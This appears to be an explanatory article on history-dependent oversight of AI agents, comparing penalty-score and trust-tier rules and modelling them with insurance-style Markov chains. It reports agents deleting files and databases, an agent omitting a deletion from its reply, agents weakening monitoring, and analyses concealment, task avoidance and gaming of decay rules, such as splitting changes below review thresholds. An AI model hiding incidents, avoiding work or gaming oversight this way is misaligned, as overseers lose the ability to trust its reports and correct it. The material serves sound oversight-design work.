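# History-dependent oversight of AI agents and the incentive to hide incidents

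## Oversight that depends on an agent's record

In history-dependent oversight, an AI agent's past record determines how closely an overseer checks its work. The overseer checks an agent more closely after recent problems and eases off as they recede into the past. An AI agent is a program that can act for a user, for example by searching files or writing code (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*), whereas an ordinary chatbot only converses. The overseer may be a person, a team or a second AI system. Its attention is limited, so watching one agent more means watching another less. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives three reasons why someone has to watch agents while they work: nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, thorough testing of multi-step behaviour costs too much for most users, and reviewing only the finished output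 misses errors.

Suppose a company has a coding agent tidy up a software project, and the agent deletes a configuration file that somebody still needs. The agent can restore the file from a backup in a few seconds, and nobody is watching. Its instructions include the company's policy that an agent that reports a deletion goes on close review for four weeks, during which a person must approve every command that changes or removes a file. The company wants to know about the mistake because it helps predict how the next clean-up job will go. But reporting it would slow the agent's work for four weeks, and the policy sets no consequence for staying silent.

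Agents that made this kind of mistake have sometimes disclosed it and sometimes not. In spring 2026 a user of the code editor Cursor posted a bug report, *CRITICAL*, about an agent that erased the user's main script during a conversation in which the user had asked for no changes to any file. The agent acknowledged the mistake in its reasoning log, which Cursor displays, but by the user's account its reply did not mention the deletion. In September, Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported the opposite behaviour from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. As InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes the case, the agent was clearing out a test copy of a project, followed 614 folders that were pointers to live files, and deleted 48,218 files it should have left alone. It then told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent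 deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* notes that the deletion also left the project's file history unrecoverable, so the agent could not have hidden the damage. Its confession is therefore weak evidence about what an agent does when it can. Neither account mentions a penalty for admitting the mistake.

### Incidents and flags

An incident is an event the overseer would want to know about, whether or not anyone notices it. Other bodies use the word more narrowly. The OECD incident monitor's entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classes those deletions as an incident because they did real and significant harm. Deleting a file that is restored within seconds might not meet that standard, but it still counts for oversight because the next file may have no backup. It can also take a while for anyone to notice an incident.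 *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites a desktop clean-up in which the user could not see what the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared.

A flag is an entry in the agent's record that marks a detected or reported incident. A monitor may flag a deletion that the user had approved, and many incidents may never be flagged. The evaluator METR keeps a catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to disclose. It also judges that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. This is limited reassurance about routine monitoring, because an incident that escaped it would have had little chance of entering the catalogue.

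Some flags come from detection and others from the agent's own report, but it can be hard to tell which kind a flag is. OpenAI's system card for its GPT-5.6 models describes a monitor that grades misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case on internal traffic, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, ran the clean-up on three different machines without asking, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be gone. An overseer who wants to treat self-reports differently has to decide whether such a late admission counts as a self-report. The choice can matter a good deal. In the model of regulation in *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), the best arrangement for the regulator suspends inspections altogether while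 a firm's self-reported violation lasts.

Oversight intensity is the amount of checking an agent gets, such as the share of its actions that someone reviews or the approvals it needs. One example is the setting, described in Cursor's reply to the bug report, that makes the agent ask before every deletion. A history-dependent rule would turn that setting on after the agent is flagged and off after enough clean work.

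### Prediction and incentive

An overseer can use an agent's record to predict problems and to shape the agent's incentives. If past flags predict future ones, the overseer finds more problems per hour of review by focusing on agents that have been flagged. An agent that expects closer review after a flag also has a reason to avoid being flagged now. A rule can serve one of these purposes well and the other badly.

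Take an overseer who cares only about prediction. Suppose each agent has its own fixed chance of a flag per task, and the average across agents is 2%. A standard Bayesian estimate for an agent with *k* flags in *n* tasks is then

(*k* + 2) / (*n* + 100),

which starts at 2% and moves toward the agent's own rate as evidence comes in. The overseer reviews each agent in proportion to this estimate. A flag on the 20th task leaves the estimate 1/120 higher than a clean task would have, about 0.8 percentage points. On the 1,900th task the difference is 1/2,000, or 0.05 points. As forecasting this is quite right, because one more observation adds little to 1,899 others. But an agent with a long record now has almost nothing to gain from being careful.

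An overseer who cares only about incentive might instead put every flagged agent on close review for four weeks and then forget the flag. A flag now costs the agent the same on task 1,900 as on task 20, so the incentive never wears out. The forecasts are bad, however. An agent with 60 flags in 2,000 tasks and a clean last month gets light review, while one with 5 flags in 2,000 tasks, the latest of them yesterday, gets close review. The overseer is spending its attention on the agent with a twelfth of the other's flag rate. (The conflict shrinks if agents change over time, say because a developer keeps updating the underlying model. Old flags then predict less, and forgetting them costs less.)

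Economists have found the same tension in ratings of firms and workers. *Motivational and informational financial ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2025) models a rating that can carry information about a firm's underlying type, the effort of the person running it, or both. In this model, the most informative rating induces the least effort. A rating about effort alone also fails, because investors would ignore it. This second problem is smaller for an overseer that can commit to a policy in advance, as the company with the four-week rule has done. *Motivational Ratings* (Hörner and Lambert, 2021) derives the rating that gets the most effort from a worker, which combines observations of different kinds and ages. Under this rating, working harder can even lower some of the worker's later ratings.

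The two purposes also call for different inspection timing. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator who inspects, at a cost, a firm that cares about its reputation for quality. When the regulator mainly wants information, scheduled reviews are best, since it learns little from an inspection soon after the last one. When it mainly wants effort, inspections should come at random with a constant probability, so that the firm always faces some chance of inspection. The model leaves out extra inspection as a punishment, which is what a flag brings under history-dependent oversight, so it is more useful as evidence that the two purposes conflict than as a guide to scheduling reviews.

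More checking does not always make an agent work harder. *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) models an overseer who cannot commit to future inspections. When trust is high, the agent slacks off and the overseer approves its work without inspecting it, until trust has fallen far enough for random inspections to start. Lowering the cost of inspections can make matters worse, because an agent under heavy inspection gets less out of the relationship and so has less reason to protect it.

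### Care, avoidance and concealment

An agent that wants fewer flags has three ways to get them. Care is effort that makes real incidents rarer, such as checking where a folder leads before emptying it. Avoidance is declining or changing work so that it raises fewer flags, whether or not this reduces harm. Concealment is leaving real incidents unreported or making them harder to detect.

Ignoring false flags, the expected number of flags is *n* × *p* × *q*. Here *n* is the number of risky tasks the agent takes on, *p* is the chance that a task produces an incident, and *q* is the chance that an incident gets into the record. Each response works on a different factor. Suppose an agent starts with 400 risky tasks, a 5% chance of an incident on each, and an even chance that any incident leads to a flag:

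| Agent's response | Risky tasks done | Incidents | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 400 | 20 | 10 |
| Care halves *p* | 400 | 10 | 5 |
| Avoidance halves *n* | 200 | 10 | 5 |
| Concealment halves *q* | 400 | 20 | 5 |

An overseer who sees only the flags sees the same improvement in all three cases. Concealment leaves the number of incidents unchanged and may well increase the harm, since nobody helps with the repair or fixes the cause. Avoidance halves the incidents but leaves 200 pieces of work undone, which also does harm. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as coworkers in an organisation, recorded 573 failed checks in which an agent waited past a deadline it knew about and 450 in which it signed off hours before its shift ended. Those agents were not necessarily avoiding flags, but a rule that rewards a clean record could easily lead to more of this behaviour.

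The boundaries are harder to draw than the definitions suggest, because an agent may refuse a risky but useful task, such as moving a company's live database, out of either care or avoidance. In April 2026, Live Science reported, a coding agent deleted the software company PocketOS's entire production database, including the backups, with a single call to its cloud provider. Refusing to make that call would have been care, but an agent that refuses every database job because such jobs tend to get it flagged is practising avoidance, even if it gives the same refusal word for word. The difference is whether the likely harm outweighs the value of the work, and the agent's own record is irrelevant to that. An overseer can at least ask for the reason, since a person can check a claim such as "There is no separate backup" and fix the problem.

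Asking permission raises the same difficulty in a milder form. Asking the user first would have saved the three wrong virtual machines. But OpenAI also tests whether its monitors can spot agents that ask for confirmation when the task is clear and no policy requires it, which it describes as a way of avoiding the task. If an agent can never be flagged for an action the user confirmed, it has a strong incentive to ask for confirmation of everything.

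An agent that restores the file and says nothing has undone the damage but concealed the incident from its overseer. Definitions of deception can miss this kind of silent repair. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, count an agent as deceptive when its final report would pass as a success although its actual course of action failed the user's goal. That covers an agent that invents the contents of a file it could not download, but not the coding agent with the backup, whose task did succeed in the end. Guo and colleagues also treat an agent as honest if the invented content itself hints that it is synthetic. An overseer with hundreds of agents to watch would probably want more than a hint, and would not accept a line in a reasoning log that nobody reads.

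Reshaping work can also become concealment. An agent might split one large change into ten small ones because small changes are easier to get right, or because each falls below the size that triggers a review. Splitting it for the second reason is concealment if it makes mistakes harder to find. Plainer cases occur in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for agents that weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission and found severe cases in 1.9% of sessions in a public set of real coding transcripts. The figure doesn't show motive, and an agent may switch off a check just because it is in the way.

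### The comparison with car insurance

Car insurers have long set premiums by a rule of this kind, the bonus-malus system. A driver who reports no accident for a set period gets a discount, and a driver who reports one pays a surcharge. *Optimal Claiming Strategies in Bonus Malus Systems and Implied Markov Chains* (Charpentier, David and Elie, 2017) describes a simple version with three premium classes. A year without a claim moves the driver to the next cheaper class, and a claim moves the driver to the next more expensive one, where one exists. The system is meant to charge bad or unlucky drivers more and to give everyone a reason to have fewer claims. It also gives drivers a reason to pay for small damage themselves to keep the discount, which actuaries call hunger for bonus. *To report or not to report* (Enzi and Thonhauser, 2026) points out that a "claim-free" driver may still have had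 losses.

Much of the insurance mathematics carries over to AI oversight, but the incentive to report is different. A driver who doesn't claim bears a loss the insurer would have paid for, so the reason to claim grows with the damage, and a bad enough crash is worth reporting whatever happens to the premium. An agent that reports a deleted file gets, at best, help restoring it, and the user bears the loss whether or not the agent reports it. The oversight rule gives the agent no more reason to report a worse incident, and may give it less, since a worse incident may bring a longer review. The incentive to report large incidents has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from the risk that somebody will find the damage anyway, or from an agent that already gives weight to the user's loss.

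## Penalty scores for AI agents and how they fade

A penalty score is a number that rises with each flag and determines how closely the overseer checks an agent. The company with the four-week rule uses about the simplest version. A flag sets the score to one, and 28 days later it drops back to zero. Since 2025, companies and researchers have published more elaborate rules for AI agents. Many of them count trust instead of penalties, so a flag lowers the number and good work raises it. A trust score of 80 out of 100 is equivalent to a penalty score of 20.

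Decay lowers a penalty score as time passes or clean actions accumulate, and it takes four main forms. Under exponential decay, each flag loses a fixed percentage of its remaining weight per day or per action. In a rolling window, a flag counts in full for a fixed period and then drops out. With a clean-period reset, the whole score returns to zero after the agent goes long enough without a flag, and any new flag restarts the wait. With stepwise levels, the agent moves between a few fixed levels of oversight, usually moving to stricter oversight immediately after a problem and returning one level at a time.

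Suppose an agent is flagged only on days 0 and 20, and each flag is worth one point. On day 30, a 28-day rolling window includes only the second flag, so the score is 1. If the score instead resets after 28 clean days, it stays at 2 until day 48. If each flag fades by 5% a day, the score on day 30 is 0.81. If each flag tightens oversight by one level and every 28 clean days relax it by one, the agent returns to its original level on day 76.

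### Exponential decay

The *Trust System* of ACGP, a protocol for governing AI agents, gives each agent a "trust debt" that decays exponentially. The debt rises by 0.1 for a low-severity flag, 0.3 for a medium one and 0.5 for a high one, and the system multiplies it by 0.95 every 24 hours. If the debt passes a threshold, the agent may move automatically to a stricter tier. The thresholds differ between tiers, and ACGP gives no figures for them.

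A flag of size *s* contributes *s* × 0.95^*t* after *t* days, so its half-life is ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or about 13.5 days. A high-severity flag contributes about 0.35 after a week and 0.24 after two, and it takes about 31 days to fade to the weight of a fresh low-severity one.

Now suppose an agent gets one low-severity flag every five days on average. New flags add 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to its debt per day, and decay removes 5% of whatever debt it has. The two balance when 5% of the debt equals 0.02, which gives a mean debt of

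0.1 × 0.2 / 0.05 = 0.4.

(That is the mean debt just before each daily reduction; just after, it is 0.38.) Starting from zero, the agent's debt gets halfway to this level in one half-life and 90% of the way in about 45 days.

An agent with one high-severity flag every 25 days has the same mean debt, since 0.5 × 0.04 / 0.05 is also 0.4, but its debt varies much more. If flags arrive at random, at most one a day, the standard deviation is about 0.31 for this agent and 0.13 for the one with frequent small flags. The debt of the agent with high-severity flags would therefore exceed a threshold of 0.7 far more often.

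With a threshold, the effect on the agent depends on how long its debt stays above the line. If the threshold is 0.25, one high-severity flag keeps a previously clean agent above it for 13.5 days, two at once for 27 days, and three for 35. The third flag adds only 8 days, so an agent whose debt is already high has less reason to avoid another flag, or to hide one.

An exponential penalty can also be one part of a larger score. Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, propose this for telecoms networks in which one vendor's AI agents call software tools from another. They score the tools, not the agents, but the same formula would work for either. Each anomaly (a detected departure from a tool's normal behaviour) adds a penalty of 100 × e^(−*t*/λ), where *t* is the time since the anomaly and λ is a constant that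 the network operator chooses. The half-life is about 0.69λ. The total penalty cannot exceed 100, so a second anomaly straight after the first adds nothing at first but makes the penalty take longer to fall.

In the paper's worked example, this penalty has a weight of 0.2, so it can take at most 20 points off a trust score that starts at 100. A trusted tool comes under closer monitoring only when its score falls below 70. Anomalies alone therefore can't trigger closer monitoring, however many there are. The tool also has to pick up other penalties, such as one for recommending settings outside the approved range. The paper describes its numbers as illustrative, and an operator should check how the parts of a score add up before copying the numbers.

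Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (April 2026) presents open-source software that scores agents from 0 to 1,000. According to Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for the toolkit, the score combines five running averages for matters such as security and output quality. Each new signal moves an average a tenth of the way toward the signal's value, so a bad signal's influence shrinks by 10% with every later signal of the same kind. Security has a weight of 0.25, so a violation by an agent with a perfect security average lowers its score by about 25 points, and seven good security signals restore more than half of the loss. This penalty is very lenient for an agent that sends hundreds of signals a day.

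### Rolling windows and the AWS tiers

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* combines a rolling window with stepwise levels. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, computes a score from 0 to 100 over an agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of it, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%. The score places the agent in one of four tiers:

| Tier | Score range | What the agent may do | Score needed to move up into it |
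|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list only | None: every new agent starts here |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Write as well, with human approval for high-risk actions | 46 |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review | 76 |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards | 96 |

An agent moves up only if its score stays above the entry mark for the whole 50-action window, and it moves down as soon as its score falls to the bottom of its range. The entry marks are five points above the bottom of each range so that an agent near a boundary doesn't flip back and forth. AWS doesn't give the formula for each component, but if each is a plain average over the window, an action that fails on every count costs two points. An agent with three such actions in its last 50 would then score 94, which is enough to stay in T4 but not to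 enter it. Promotion can be slow because a bad action may hold the score below the entry mark for 50 actions, and the agent then needs another 50 above it.

The AWS design also sets a minimum safety score, though AWS gives no figure for it. The system demotes an agent that falls below this minimum at once, whatever its total score. Without this rule, an agent with a safety score of zero and full marks on everything else would score 80 and belong in T3. The system also demotes an agent at once if it detects an injection, meaning hostile instructions planted in something the agent reads. The share of proposed actions that operators reject caps the safety score, so if they reject 30%, it can't exceed 70. When one agent delegates work to another, the action gets the lowest tier in the chain, so a demoted agent can't regain its access by passing the job to a trusted one.

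Li, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEFLOW*, use a rolling window in a statistical test for promotion. SAFEFLOW is a research framework that limits which information an agent may see and act on. A violation immediately moves the agent to a level too low to see information as sensitive as what it mishandled. To move up again, the agent needs an estimated chance of behaving properly above a threshold, for example 0.98. The estimate is

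(1 + *S*) / (2 + *S* + *V*),

where *S* counts the clean operations among the agent's last 100 and *V* counts the violations, with more weight on operations that involve sensitive information. This is the mean of a Beta distribution that starts out treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

If every operation has a weight of one, 100 clean operations give a score of 0.990. One violation among them lowers it to 0.9804, which just passes, and two lower it to 0.971, which doesn't. A new agent needs 49 clean operations to pass. But if an agent handles only information with a weight below 0.48, even 100 clean operations will not get it past the threshold, so an agent on routine work might never earn promotion. The window solves a problem with the lifetime estimate discussed earlier, in which a flag on the 1,900th task hardly mattered. With the window, a new violation counts as much for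 an old agent as for a new one.

AWS and SAFEFLOW both keep one record per agent. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a separate tier for each skill, so that an agent's mistakes with databases need not affect its tier for writing documentation. They group an agent's outputs into windows and measure the share that a human had to correct. Promotion requires a share that is below a ceiling and lower than it was three windows earlier, and a person's explicit approval. Taken literally, the second condition is impossible for a skill that needed no corrections three windows earlier, because the share can't fall below zero. Weber and Taneja also warn that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend occasionally planting known errors to test this. AWS plants test cases with known correct behaviour among an agent's real work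 to check the agent.

### Clean periods and block counters

Sharma and colleagues add a clean-period reset to their exponential penalty. A tool under closer monitoring regains full trust only after 14 days without an anomaly and with a score of at least 80. Its anomaly count then returns to zero. An anomaly on day 13 restarts the wait. A tool that has lost all trust must pass a new observation period of at least seven days, and each further loss of trust doubles that minimum, up to 56 days.

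The shortest clean period is a single success. In Microsoft's toolkit, 20 failed tool calls in a row quarantine an agent for 15 minutes, but one successful call resets the count to zero. An agent that fails 19 times, succeeds once and fails 19 more times therefore doesn't trigger the rule. The toolkit also keeps a cumulative count of the agent's attempts to use capabilities it doesn't have. Successes don't reset this count, and ten such attempts trigger a quarantine.

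Claude Code works in a similar way. In its auto mode, a second AI model called a classifier reviews risky actions in place of the user and blocks those that go beyond the user's request. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. These limits are fixed. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. The count toward 20 lasts for the whole session and resets only when it reaches 20. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the counters as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

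Some of these blocks are mistakes. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, an agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions. Three false blocks in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, but a blocked agent may well try something similar next. Anthropic's documentation attributes most repeated blocks to the classifier's lack of information about the user's systems, which is a limitation of the overseer rather than the agent.

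Reaching the limit may not make oversight any stricter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, whereas the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Human review, supposedly the closer check, was therefore much weaker. The comparison is a little unfair to the fallback, since a user who sees a request after three blocks has more reason to read it than one who has been approving requests all afternoon. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Still, a history-dependent rule helps only if the extra checking catches problems, and an overseer should measure whether it does before relying on it.

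In automated runs with no person to ask, Claude Code originally stopped the process at the limit. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the blocked action and lets the agent carry on, so past blocks have no further effect on oversight.

### Calendar time and number of actions

A rule can measure the age of a flag in days or in actions. The choice matters more for AI agents than for drivers, because most people drive a similar amount from one year to the next, while agents vary widely in how many actions they take. An AWS window of 50 actions lasts two and a half days for an agent that takes 20 actions a day, and 36 minutes for one that takes 2,000. ACGP's half-life of 13.5 days covers 270 actions by the first agent and 27,000 by the second.

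Calendar decay reduces an idle agent's penalty as fast as a busy one's, so an agent can wait out a flag by declining work. If the penalty fades with the number of actions instead, the flag stays until the agent has done something, which at least produces evidence about how it behaves now. But an agent that can choose its own actions could clear the flag with easy ones, such as reading files it doesn't need. Weighting operations by sensitivity, as SAFEFLOW does, makes this harder. Calendar decay does suit agents whose underlying model changes often, since their old flags lose predictive value however few actions they take.

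Some systems let penalties fade both with time and with successful actions. ACGP keeps a trust score alongside its trust debt. A blocked action lowers the score by 0.10 and a successful one raises it by 0.02, so five successes make up for a block even if they all happen within a minute. The debt from a flag on the same action would have barely changed by then. Microsoft's toolkit includes an optional component that reverses the effect of time, so that an agent without recent positive signals loses two points of trust an hour. In the tutorial's example, a medium-severity policy violation removes 50 points, as many as 25 idle hours would. This hourly loss removes the reward for waiting, but it penalizes an agent that had no work to do almost like one that broke a rule.

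Claude Code's rule is the only one of these with a documented large-scale deployment. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Microsoft's rules are working software that anyone can install. Its announcement lists integrations with several agent frameworks but no organisation that relies on the trust scores. AWS offers its weights and tiers as a starting template.

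| Rule | How flags fade | Clock | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACGP, trust debt | Exponential, 5% a day | Calendar | Published protocol |
| Sharma and colleagues | Exponential, with a 14-day clean period and levels | Calendar | Proposal with simulations |
| Microsoft, trust score | Exponential, 10% per signal | Actions | Released software |
| AWS | Rolling window of 50 actions, with four levels | Actions | Template |
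| Li and colleagues | Rolling window of 100 operations, with levels | Actions | Research framework |
| Weber and Taneja | Windows of outputs, with levels for each skill | Actions | Proposal with a small pilot |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Consecutive count, plus a session total | Actions | In use |

### What makes recovery slower

Most of these rules come with no measurements of how their settings affect an agent's return to light oversight. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) provides some for its own stepwise rule. The rule scores an agent's condition as 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk and divides the scores into six bands, one for each level of authority. To rise by a level, an agent must score at least 0.05 above the top of its current band three times in a row. It moves down only if its score drops by more than 0.10 in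 a single interval, and it then goes straight to the level that matches the new score.

Shihab and colleagues ran the rule on 100 simulated histories of 100 intervals each. Conditions got worse at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. They then changed one setting at a time and measured how long after interval 60 the first step up came:

| Setting | Values tried | Mean intervals to the first step up |
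|---|---|---|
| Margin above the band | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 9.18, 10.72, 12.57 |
| Good scores needed in a row | 2, 3, 4 | 9.48, 10.72, 11.74 |
| Drop that triggers a restriction | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 10.72 in each case |
| Weights in the score | Four combinations | 9.99 to 12.58, with no steady trend |

A wider margin and a longer required run both slow recovery. Each extra good score required adds more than one interval on average, presumably because random variation sometimes breaks a run and the agent has to start again. The size of the drop that triggers a restriction makes no difference, because every simulated fall exceeded all three values. These figures cover only the first step up, and an agent that fell several levels would need much longer to recover fully.

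The study also compares this rule with a symmetric one, which requires three readings in a row for moves in either direction. The symmetric rule took two intervals longer to restrict an agent and 17.14 intervals to give back the first level, against 10.72 for the asymmetric rule. A likely reason for the faster recovery is that the asymmetric rule often drops the agent further to begin with, and the next level up is then easier to reach. Faster recovery therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent spends less time under close oversight.

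The rule did badly when conditions worsened slowly. When the same total decline was spread over 5 intervals, the rule restricted the agent in only 4 of the 100 histories, and it restricted the agent in none when the decline was slower, up to 20 intervals. The agent held more authority than its score justified for about 16 to 19 of the 20 bad intervals, compared with fewer than one after a sudden drop and about 10 under the symmetric rule. This happened because the rule reacts to the speed of a decline and ignores its depth. AWS's tiers would not have this problem, because an agent moves down whenever its score reaches the bottom of its tier's range, however slowly it got there.

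These results all come from random numbers standing in for trust, stability and risk. No AI agent took part, so the study can show how the rule's arithmetic works but not how an agent would respond to it. Two agents with the same current score of 0.536 could be at level 0 and level 3 purely because of their pasts, which matters for any stepwise rule. If their scores then stay steady, the lower agent climbs to level 2 in six intervals and stops there, because the next step up needs a score of 0.55. The other agent stays at level 3, so part of an old restriction can last indefinitely. Shihab and colleagues suggest letting the inherited level fade during long stable periods, but they have not tested this.

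## The long-run distribution of agents across oversight levels

Under a stepwise rule, an agent keeps moving between oversight levels for as long as it is in use, because careful agents are sometimes flagged and careless ones have some clean weeks. The share of time each agent spends at each level determines how many reviewers an overseer needs and whether they spend their time on the risky agents. Actuaries worked out how to calculate the equivalent shares for drivers moving between car insurance classes decades ago. The three-class system in *Optimal Claiming Strategies in Bonus Malus Systems and Implied Markov Chains* is small enough to work through by hand.

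### A three-level example

Replace the three premium classes with light, medium and close review, and the insurance year with a week. As with the drivers, a week without a flag moves the agent down one level and a week with at least one flag moves it up one, where there is a level to move to. Suppose for now that every incident leads to a flag and that there are no false flags. If incidents come at random at an average rate of λ per week, the chance of a clean week is *p* = e^(−λ). The chances for next week are then:

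| Level this week | Light next week | Medium next week | Close next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | *p* | 1 − *p* | 0 |
| Medium | *p* | 0 | 1 − *p* |
| Close | 0 | *p* | 1 − *p* |

This is a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. An agent on medium review has the same chance of moving to each level whether it came down from close review or up from light review. The table is the chain's transition matrix, in which each row gives the probabilities of an agent's next level given its current one and adds up to 1.

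Over many weeks, the share of time the agent spends at each level settles to a fixed value, whichever level it started from. These shares are the stationary distribution. If 1,000 similar agents have been working for a long time, the expected number at each level in any week is 1,000 times that level's share.

To find the shares, count the moves between light and medium review. An agent can't move up from light review twice without coming back down in between, so in the long run the two moves are equally common. Upward moves happen in a fraction *s*₁(1 − *p*) of weeks, where *s*₁ is the share of time on light review, and downward moves happen in a fraction *s*₂*p*. Setting these equal gives *s*₂ = *s*₁(1 − *p*)/*p*. The same argument applies between medium and close review, so the three shares are in the proportions

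1 : (1 − *p*)/*p* : ((1 − *p*)/*p*)².

For an agent with one incident every two weeks on average, λ is 0.5, *p* is 0.607 and the proportions are 1 : 0.649 : 0.421. Dividing each number by their sum gives the shares. To turn shares into cost, suppose that an agent takes up 1 hour of a reviewer's time per week on light review, 5 on medium and 20 on close:

| | Light | Medium | Close | Mean review hours per week |
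|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier agent, λ = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 6.1 |
| Safer agent, λ = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.6 |

The riskier agent has five times as many incidents and gets 3.9 times as much review. It spends a fifth of its time under close review, the strictest level, which accounts for two thirds of its review hours. The total review hours for the whole scheme therefore depend heavily on how many hours close review requires.

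Actuaries measure how closely a system's premiums follow risk by its efficiency, which is the percentage rise in the average premium when the claim rate rises by 1%. At an efficiency of 1, the average premium rises in proportion to the claim rate. If review hours replace premiums, the efficiency in the example is about 1.1 for the riskier agent and 0.46 for the safer one. Real insurance systems are less efficient. In *A Comparative Analysis of 30 Bonus-Malus Systems*, Lemaire and Zi (1994) simulated systems from 22 countries for a driver who averages one claim every ten years, and found efficiencies from 0.001 under Italy's old rules to 0.449 under Switzerland's new ones.

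One reason is that most drivers end up in the cheapest classes, where they all pay much the same. A driver with one claim in ten years moves down a class in each of the nine clean years, so a claim would have to move the driver up nine classes to balance them. Lemaire and Zi thought that insurers could not sell such a policy. Even the new Swiss system, which they ranked as the toughest of the 30, added only four classes per claim and left 54% of these drivers in the cheapest of its 22 classes. If flags are rare and each one moves an AI agent up only one oversight level, nearly all agents will likewise be on light review nearly all the time.

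### What hiding does to the levels

Suppose the riskier agent now hides each incident with probability one half, independently of the others. If incidents follow a Poisson process (the standard model of events that occur independently at a constant rate), the ones it doesn't hide also follow a Poisson process, at half the rate. The agent therefore gets an average of 0.25 flags a week instead of 0.5, and its chance of a week without flags rises to e^(−0.25), or 0.78. Its long-run shares at the three oversight levels become 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06, and its average review time falls from 6.1 hours a week to 3.0.

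An honest agent with half the incident rate has exactly the same shares. The match goes further than the long-run averages, because the two agents' flags follow the same random process. Any sequence of levels is as likely for one as for the other, so an overseer who kept the full history of levels for years would still be unable to tell them apart. (The insurance paper allows at most one accident per period, which gives slightly different numbers but leads to the same conclusion.)

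The overseer can work out the rate of flags, which in this example is ln(1 + *s*₂/*s*₁), or 0.25 per week for both agents. An honest agent with one incident every four weeks would produce this rate, but so would an agent with twice as many incidents that hides half of them, or one with ten times as many that hides nine tenths.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with unreported disease. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) models tuberculosis in Brazil, where the expected number of recorded cases is the true rate multiplied by the chance that a case gets recorded. A high rate of disease with poor recording can therefore produce the same count as a lower rate with better recording. To separate the two, a researcher needs either some places where the count is complete or an outside estimate of the reporting rate. The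 World Health Organization's inventory studies provide outside estimates, which put the share of cases Brazil detected at 91% in 2012, 84% in 2013 and 87% in 2014.

An overseer could count all of an AI agent's incidents in a few randomly chosen weeks by checking everything the agent did in them. If the check finds 20 incidents and only 10 are in the record, the reporting rate is about one half. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses a different method, based on duplicate reports from city residents. The first report establishes that an incident exists, and the rate at which further reports of it arrive shows how readily people report. This could work for an outage that many users notice, but not for a deleted file that only the agent knows about.

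Stoner and colleagues also found that they could not determine from their model alone whether a factor associated with fewer recorded cases made the disease rarer or the reporting worse. An overseer has the same problem when flags fall after a new penalty rule takes effect, because agents may be taking more care or hiding more incidents.

So far the chance that an incident leads to a flag has been the same at every level. That assumption is reasonable for drivers, but closer review of an AI agent is supposed to catch more. Suppose half of the riskier agent's incidents go unflagged under light review and none do at the other two levels. The shares are then 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. With a constant flag rate, the medium share squared always equals the light share times the close share. Here the two figures are 0.052 and 0.092. The overseer can infer from this difference that the flag rate changes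 with the level, but not why. The agent may hide incidents when few people are looking, the monitors may miss them, or incidents may be more common under close review, perhaps because waiting for approvals causes mistakes.

### Whether stricter levels hold riskier agents

If all agents report honestly, the levels sort them by risk. *Stationary probabilities and the monotone likelihood ratio in bonus-malus systems* (Ágoston and Papp, 2025) proves a strong version of this for car insurance. For two drivers with different risks, the ratio of the riskier driver's long-run share of time in a class to the safer driver's rises with every step toward the most expensive class. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property.

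In the three-level example, the ratios for the riskier and the safer agent are 0.54 on light review, 3.3 on medium and 21 on close. So in a fleet with equal numbers of each kind, the odds that an agent on close review is a riskier one are about 21 to 1. Each step up multiplies the ratio by the same factor, about 6.2, which makes the property easy to see here.

It is less obvious when a flag costs more than one level. Suppose there are five levels, a clean week moves an agent down one, and a week with a flag moves it up two:

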